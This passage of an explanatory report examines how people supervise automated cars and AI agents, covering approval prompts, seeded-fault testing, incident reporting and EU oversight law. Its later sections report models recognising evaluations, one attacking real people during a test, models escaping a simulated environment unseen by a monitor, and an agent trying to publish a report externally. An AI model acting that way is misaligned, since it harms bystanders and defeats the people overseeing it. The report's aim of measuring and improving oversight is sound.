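After adjusting for how often people normally drove hands-free, Mueller and colleagues found that owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely to choose no hands when the pickup was close and 48% less likely when it had swerved. There was no significant difference when no vehicles were nearby. The absolute difference in the most dangerous situation was small. Before adjustment, about 5% of owners of cooperative systems chose no hands, compared with about 10% of other owners.

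The survey recorded intentions, and people may be more careful when they imagine a swerving truck than when they meet one while eating lunch. The cars also weren't assigned at random. Most owners in all four groups believed that their system stayed on while they steered, so a better understanding of the design can't by itself explain the Ford and Nissan owners' answers. Sharing the steering with the system may have built a habit they didn't notice, or the cars may attract different kinds of drivers. A trial that lent drivers the same car with cooperative steering switched on or off could separate these explanations.

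Requiring drivers to keep a hand on the wheel has had mixed results. It made no measurable difference on Volvo's track, but it seemed to help in a simulator experiment by Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), reported in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*. Participants supervised an automated car while doing a memory task on a laptop, and the car was programmed to drive straight through two obstacles. At the first, 10 of the 13 people with their hands off the wheel did nothing, compared with 2 of the 13 who kept a hand on it. At the second, two people in each group did nothing. Both groups looked away about three quarters of the time, so holding the wheel didn't reduce distraction. It may have made it more obvious what to do, whereas Volvo's drivers were already watching the object and expected the car to avoid it.

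Surveys give mixed evidence on whether drivers would welcome having more to do. In the survey described in IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation*, drivers appeared to prefer features that required them to stay engaged. But only 13% to 18% of the owners Mueller and colleagues surveyed preferred to be involved in the steering, and about two thirds or more would rather let the system handle things. The results may differ because people like the idea of being in control more than the work it involves.

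Similar measures for AI assistants make people think before they see or accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. One version made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. Taken together, these versions reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than ordinary explanations did, but did not eliminate it. They most helped people who enjoy demanding thought.

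People gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that chose designs by customer satisfaction would again tend to pick the wrong one. If users could turn the feature off, those who most needed it might be the first to do so.

Pauses might be more acceptable if they came only when needed. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), Srinivasan and Thomason estimated people's trust during a task and intervened when it was very high or very low. They tested this on members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Giving reasons against the AI's answer when trust was high, and reasons for it when trust was low, reduced inappropriate reliance by 38% in the best case. Forcing a pause when trust was high also reduced overreliance. To work in ordinary use, the method would need a good way to estimate trust without asking people to rate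 it.

In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who gave their own diagnosis before seeing GPT-4's did not clearly do better than those who saw GPT-4's opinion first. GPT-4 was usually right, so making clinicians more independent of it could not help much on average. Forcing users to reflect is more promising where the assistant is often wrong and the user can notice the errors, or where a single wrong answer could do great harm.

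### Relying less on the supervisor

A backup can reduce harm without requiring the user to become more attentive or better informed. Suppose it fails to stop a share b of the failures that get past the driver. Joint risk then becomes

R = f × m × b

where b is measured on the failures that the driver actually misses, which may be harder to catch than average. If b is 50%, drivers could miss up to twice as many failures as before without raising the risk above its original level. The backup is thus some protection against the complacency it may cause, though only up to that point.

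Cabrall and colleagues tested automation as a backup that takes over from a human driver if an eye tracker detects distraction. Across four versions of the backup, drivers failed to notice or try to avoid an obstacle in 3 of 102 encounters, while drivers supervising automation did not respond in 16 of 52. The comparison is rough because the researchers judged awareness by watching the drivers in the backup trials but used steering and brake records for those supervising automation.

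However, drivers with the backup hit the obstacle in 45 of 102 encounters, while people driving without automation had no collisions in 24 encounters. The researchers attribute 37 of the 45 collisions to artefacts of the experiment rather than complacency. In 18 of these, the system malfunctioned, for example by giving control back to a driver it had classed as distracted. In the other 19, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but couldn't get control back from the automation. Those 19 are hard to dismiss, because a backup that prevents an alert driver from steering away is itself dangerous. Drivers rated their success at driving safely about the same with the backup as under supervised automation, so the problem would not have shown up in their ratings.

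Some versions of the backup switched on whenever the driver looked away for too long, while others also required a hazard ahead or a risk of leaving the road. Among drivers who could see when the backup was on, average satisfaction was 3.9 out of 10 with the first kind and 6.3 with the second. Cabrall and colleagues also tried hiding the backup's status, in case people who knew about it let themselves get more distracted. Drivers were distracted 55% of the time with the status hidden and 53% with it visible. Hiding it therefore brought no measurable benefit, and it would be hard to keep a backup secret from a car's owner.

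Automatic emergency braking is a simpler backup and roughly halves rear-end crashes. According to Mueller, collision warnings alone reduced those crashes by only 27%. Automatic braking doesn't need the driver to notice a warning, understand it and react in time. Mueller adds that many drivers in lane-departure crashes are asleep or otherwise incapacitated, so a warning may not help them. Drivers can also turn warnings off, and only 57% of cars with lane departure warning but no automatic correction had the warning switched on.

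Drivers no longer have to seek out automatic emergency braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers now fit it to nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the US. These systems still have gaps at high speed and in the dark, as in the San Antonio crash. A federal rule will require new vehicles to brake automatically for a vehicle ahead at up to 90 mph, and will require the braking systems to work in daylight and darkness. The rule takes effect in September 2029, although NHTSA is seeking to delay it until 2031.

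For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is an automated check like Anthropic's, which blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers refused. Replacing approval prompts with such a check removes a step that reassures users, so some may feel less safe even if fewer dangerous commands get through.

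## What the evidence implies for deploying AI assistants and agents

An organisation that replaces approval prompts with an automated check still has to decide which actions a person should review, and to find out whether that review works. Most of the evidence on how people supervise machines comes from cars, so its usefulness here depends on how similar supervising an AI agent is to supervising a car.

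### How far the comparison with cars holds

Supervising an AI agent is much like supervising a Level 2 car. The NTSB describes the car's driver as an "automation monitor" who must always be ready to take over when the system misses a hazard. Someone supervising an agent also waits for rare failures with little to do in between, and tends to let the agent run with less approval as they get used to it.

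Agents are easier to supervise than automated cars in some ways. An agent can hold a command for an hour until somebody reads it, whereas a car at 70 mph can't stop in its lane while someone checks whether the shape ahead is a parked van. People can also undo most of what an agent does.

But people can undo a mistake only if they notice it. Drivers learn of a crash at once, whereas Anthropic took about seven months to discover its unauthorised-access incident of January 2026. Unnoticed failures also weaken the rule of three, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If people discover only a share d of failures during the period, n tasks without a known failure give a bound of about 3/(d × n). A user who would notice one failure in three, and has noticed none in 300 tasks, can rule out only failure rates above 3%. If the user would notice every failure, the bound would be 1%.

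An agent's tasks also vary more than a commuter's roads. Those 300 tasks might be 30 each of ten kinds, from tidying files to changing a database. If the risk differs between kinds, the user has evidence from only 30 tasks of each kind. The failure rate for any one kind could still be about 10%, even if the user notices every failure.

AI agents also differ from cars in how their software changes, though only in degree, since carmakers update their cars too. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made its automated check the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, except for users who had already fixed a different setting. An update can bring an improvement or a fault to everyone overnight, making their past experience less relevant. The car studies are therefore a poor guide to how often agents will fail, though they remain a reasonable guide to how people will supervise them.

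### Measuring people and AI together

An organisation should test an AI system with the people who will use it, as well as testing the model alone. Testing the model alone is cheap and easy to repeat, but the results can be very misleading, as Bean and colleagues' study of medical chatbots showed.

Measuring the miss rate, m, takes staff time, and the results go out of date. A firm can rerun an automated test after every update, but it can't ask 100 employees to repeat a trial every few weeks. A reasonable compromise is to measure the failure rate, f, for each version and m less often. However, m could rise unnoticed between trials if a better version makes people less careful.

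Seeded faults are the most practical way to measure m. The number needed depends on E, the acceptable margin of error:

n = 1.96² × m(1 − m) / E²

A firm that doesn't know its miss rate can assume 50%, the rate that requires the largest sample. It then needs about 96 planted faults for a margin of 10 percentage points. Halving the margin to 5 points takes four times as many, or about 384.

### A worked example

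Suppose a firm's 500 developers use coding agents that propose a million actions a month, of which 10,000 are irreversible. One in 1,000 actions is harmful, whether reversible or not, so the agents propose 990 harmful reversible actions and 10 harmful irreversible ones. Every action needs a developer's approval, and developers miss 90% of the harmful ones.

For reversible actions, joint risk also includes a factor u, the share of harmful actions that nobody undoes in time. Suppose u is 20%, each harmful reversible action that nobody undoes costs the firm $100, and each harmful irreversible action costs $10,000.

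The firm tries letting reversible actions run without approval. It then plants one harmful, irreversible command among the approval prompts shown to each of 96 developers, and 29 approve it. The share of harmful commands approved, m, is therefore about 30% for irreversible actions, plus or minus nine percentage points.

| | Approve every action | Approve only irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per developer per month | 2,000 | 20 |
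| Joint risk per reversible action (f × m × u) | 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,600 | 0.001 × 1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000 |
| Joint risk per irreversible action (f × m) | 0.001 × 0.9, or 1 in 1,100 | 0.001 × 0.3, or 1 in 3,300 |
| Lasting harms per month, reversible | 178 | 198 |
| Lasting harms per month, irreversible | 9 | 3 |
| Monthly loss | $108,000 | $50,000 |

Lasting harms rise from 187 to 201 a month, yet the loss falls by more than half. A manager who counted only incidents would think the change had made things worse. The change also cuts the time spent on prompts from about 1,400 hours a month (five seconds on each of a million) to about 330 (two minutes on each of 10,000).

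The drop in m from 90% to 30% may be optimistic, but the change would be worthwhile even if m for irreversible actions fell only to 88%. Sorting the actions correctly matters more than the size of the drop. If the firm mistook a fifth of irreversible actions for reversible ones, those would run without review, and irreversible harms would rise from 3 to 4.4 a month.

Seeded faults also let the firm estimate how many real failures nobody has noticed:

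failures missed = failures caught × m / (1 − m)

If developers refuse seven harmful irreversible commands in a month, about three others probably got through. The margin of error on m alone gives a range of about 1.9 to 4.5. The estimate also assumes that the real failures are as easy to spot as the planted ones, and it is too low if they are subtler.

Planting faults can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In this example, the 96 planted commands outnumber the month's real ones by nearly ten to one, and developers who hear about the test will probably look harder for a while. Spreading the faults over a year would reduce this problem, but the agents might change several times before the firm had its answer. Telling developers straight afterwards that a fault was planted should help prevent the loss of trust in the agent that worried Bainbridge. The firm must also make sure a planted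 command can't run.

### Deciding what an agent may do alone

A good record on routine tasks is poor evidence about rare dangers, yet people naturally give an agent more freedom after it has done well. It makes more sense to set limits according to the harm an action could do. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that potential harm grows with an agent's access and with the stakes of the setting. An organisation can judge the access and the stakes before the agent has done anything.

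A firm could decide how much autonomy to give agents by using a severity scale like the one Anthropic used to grade flagged sessions. That scale runs from 0, for a fully reversible action within the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. The firm could let agents act alone at the bottom of the scale, require approval in the middle and forbid actions at the top. Anthropic already designs its check never to approve sending secrets or private code outside the user's systems. Users who want to send them must leave the automated mode or run the command themselves.

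A command that is harmless in one place can be disastrous in another. Publishing a file on a public code-sharing site is routine for an open-source project. At Anthropic, Claude tried to publish a report on such a site after an upload to an internal drive failed. A check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Strict limits also cause delays, since an agent working overnight may wait until morning for an answer.

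An agent should ask people for few enough decisions that they can think about each one. Claude Code returns to asking for approval after the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so a prompt at that point is a sign of something unusual. But the person who receives it may not have followed the work. Bainbridge described the same problem in operators who have to take over suddenly. The prompt should therefore explain what the agent was doing and what the proposed action would change.

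### Reporting incidents with the amount of use

After the two fatal Ford crashes, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes. It also asked that the cars record whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts the driver received and any faults. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash only about a month after it happened, when NTSB investigators asked about it. Without Ford's help, neither the investigators nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

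The NTSB also wants driver monitoring systems to add up short glances away from the road and detect when a driver is looking at a phone held in front of the windshield. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what a system can do, which is similar to limiting an agent according to the harm it could cause.

These measures would improve crash counts but wouldn't produce crash rates, because they don't cover mileage. In 2017, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report the miles driven with automation on. The NTSB closed that recommendation in 2026 and classed NHTSA's response as unacceptable. AI developers could report the equivalent figure fairly easily, since many already record how much people use their agents.

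The amount of use is evidence of safety only if the failure could have happened during that use. Anthropic found three cases of unauthorised access in a search of about 141,000 records, or one in 47,000. Its wider search found four cases in 481 million records, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, but only 9.2 million of the records in the wider search had even possible signs of internet access, which this failure requires.

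Reporting also has drawbacks. Records of agents' work can contain private code and conversations, and the company that searches its records most thoroughly may look the most dangerous, as Tesla may in the federal crash reports. Comparisons between companies would be fairer if each published how many records it searched, and how.

### Tests that models recognise

Careless supervision would matter less if an agent almost never did anything harmful. Developers try to show this with tests before release, but models often suspect they are being tested. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

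A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior, but the suspicion still limits what a good result can show. Suppose a model takes no harmful action in 1,000 test runs but suspects a test in 960 of them. If suspicion makes it behave better, only the other 40 runs resemble ordinary use, and 40 runs without a harmful action rule out only failure rates above about 7% (at 95% confidence).

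cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's own audit linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 32% to 36% for three other recent models. The article argues that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Customers need that figure to interpret the safety results. peralice's small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 shows that developers can at least try to measure it.

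Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a software supply chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the evaluation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise against dismissing bad behaviour on the grounds that the model thought it was in a simulation.

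More realistic tests help. In AISI's simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company, models considered the possibility that they were being tested much less often than in a standard set-up. Developers can also monitor real use, but AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this is getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than AISI expected.

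In one of AISI's experiments, models tried to escape a simulated restricted environment while a monitor reviewed their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the least protected environment, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped without an alert in about 16% of all runs.

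The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so its results don't show how often an agent would get past a check in ordinary work. But Claude Code's check also works without the agent's explanations, so its high catch rate in Anthropic's experiment may not hold as agents become more capable. In the formula with a backup, R = f × m × b, better agents could lower f while raising b, even if people supervised them as carefully as before.

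### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, override its output and stop it.

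Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, which it calls automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this second check in areas such as policing and border control.

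The duty does not apply yet because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) cautions companies against treating the change as a broad pause. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside both groups.

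A fair criticism of Article 14 is that it assumes capable overseers and relies on their being aware of automation bias, when awareness wasn't enough to prevent that bias in Skitka's students or the physicians in Pakistan. The Act requires providers to declare a system's accuracy, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many of the system's errors overseers catch. A firm could satisfy much of the article's wording by appointing a trained reviewer with a stop button, even if that reviewer missed 90% of failures.

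The word "effectively" allows a stricter reading, under which regulators could ask for seeded-fault results. These would be better evidence than a training certificate, but producing them would burden small organisations, which may not have enough staff or decisions to plant 96 faults without everybody noticing.

The Act's rules on records have a similar weakness. Its definition of a serious incident covers only failures that lead to harm, so it leaves out those that someone caught in time. Providers of high-risk systems must keep logs for at least six months, and longer where the system's purpose calls for it, but Anthropic took more than six months to discover its January incident.

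### The cost of too much caution

All these practices take time and money, but refusing to use AI has costs too. In the worked example, banning the agents would save the remaining $50,000 a month in expected losses. If a developer's time costs $100 an hour, the ban would pay for itself only if the agents saved each of the 500 developers less than an hour a month. Rare disasters could change that calculation. For example, a one-in-1,000 chance each month of a $50 million leak would double the expected loss. But that risk is a better reason to keep agents away from the firm's secrets than to ban them entirely.

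Harm from distrust is also harder to see. A patient whose doctor ignored an assistant's correct advice will probably never appear in a report of AI incidents, although ignoring correct advice was the more common error in Chanda and colleagues' study. Someone who takes an ordinary taxi because they are afraid of a Waymo is probably choosing the more dangerous ride.

Too many safeguards can also lead people to remove them. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point switched off all prompts or told the program to stop asking about a type of command. The software company Gusto adopted the automated check because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether. A firm that responds to every incident by adding another prompt may end up with more actions that nobody reviews.
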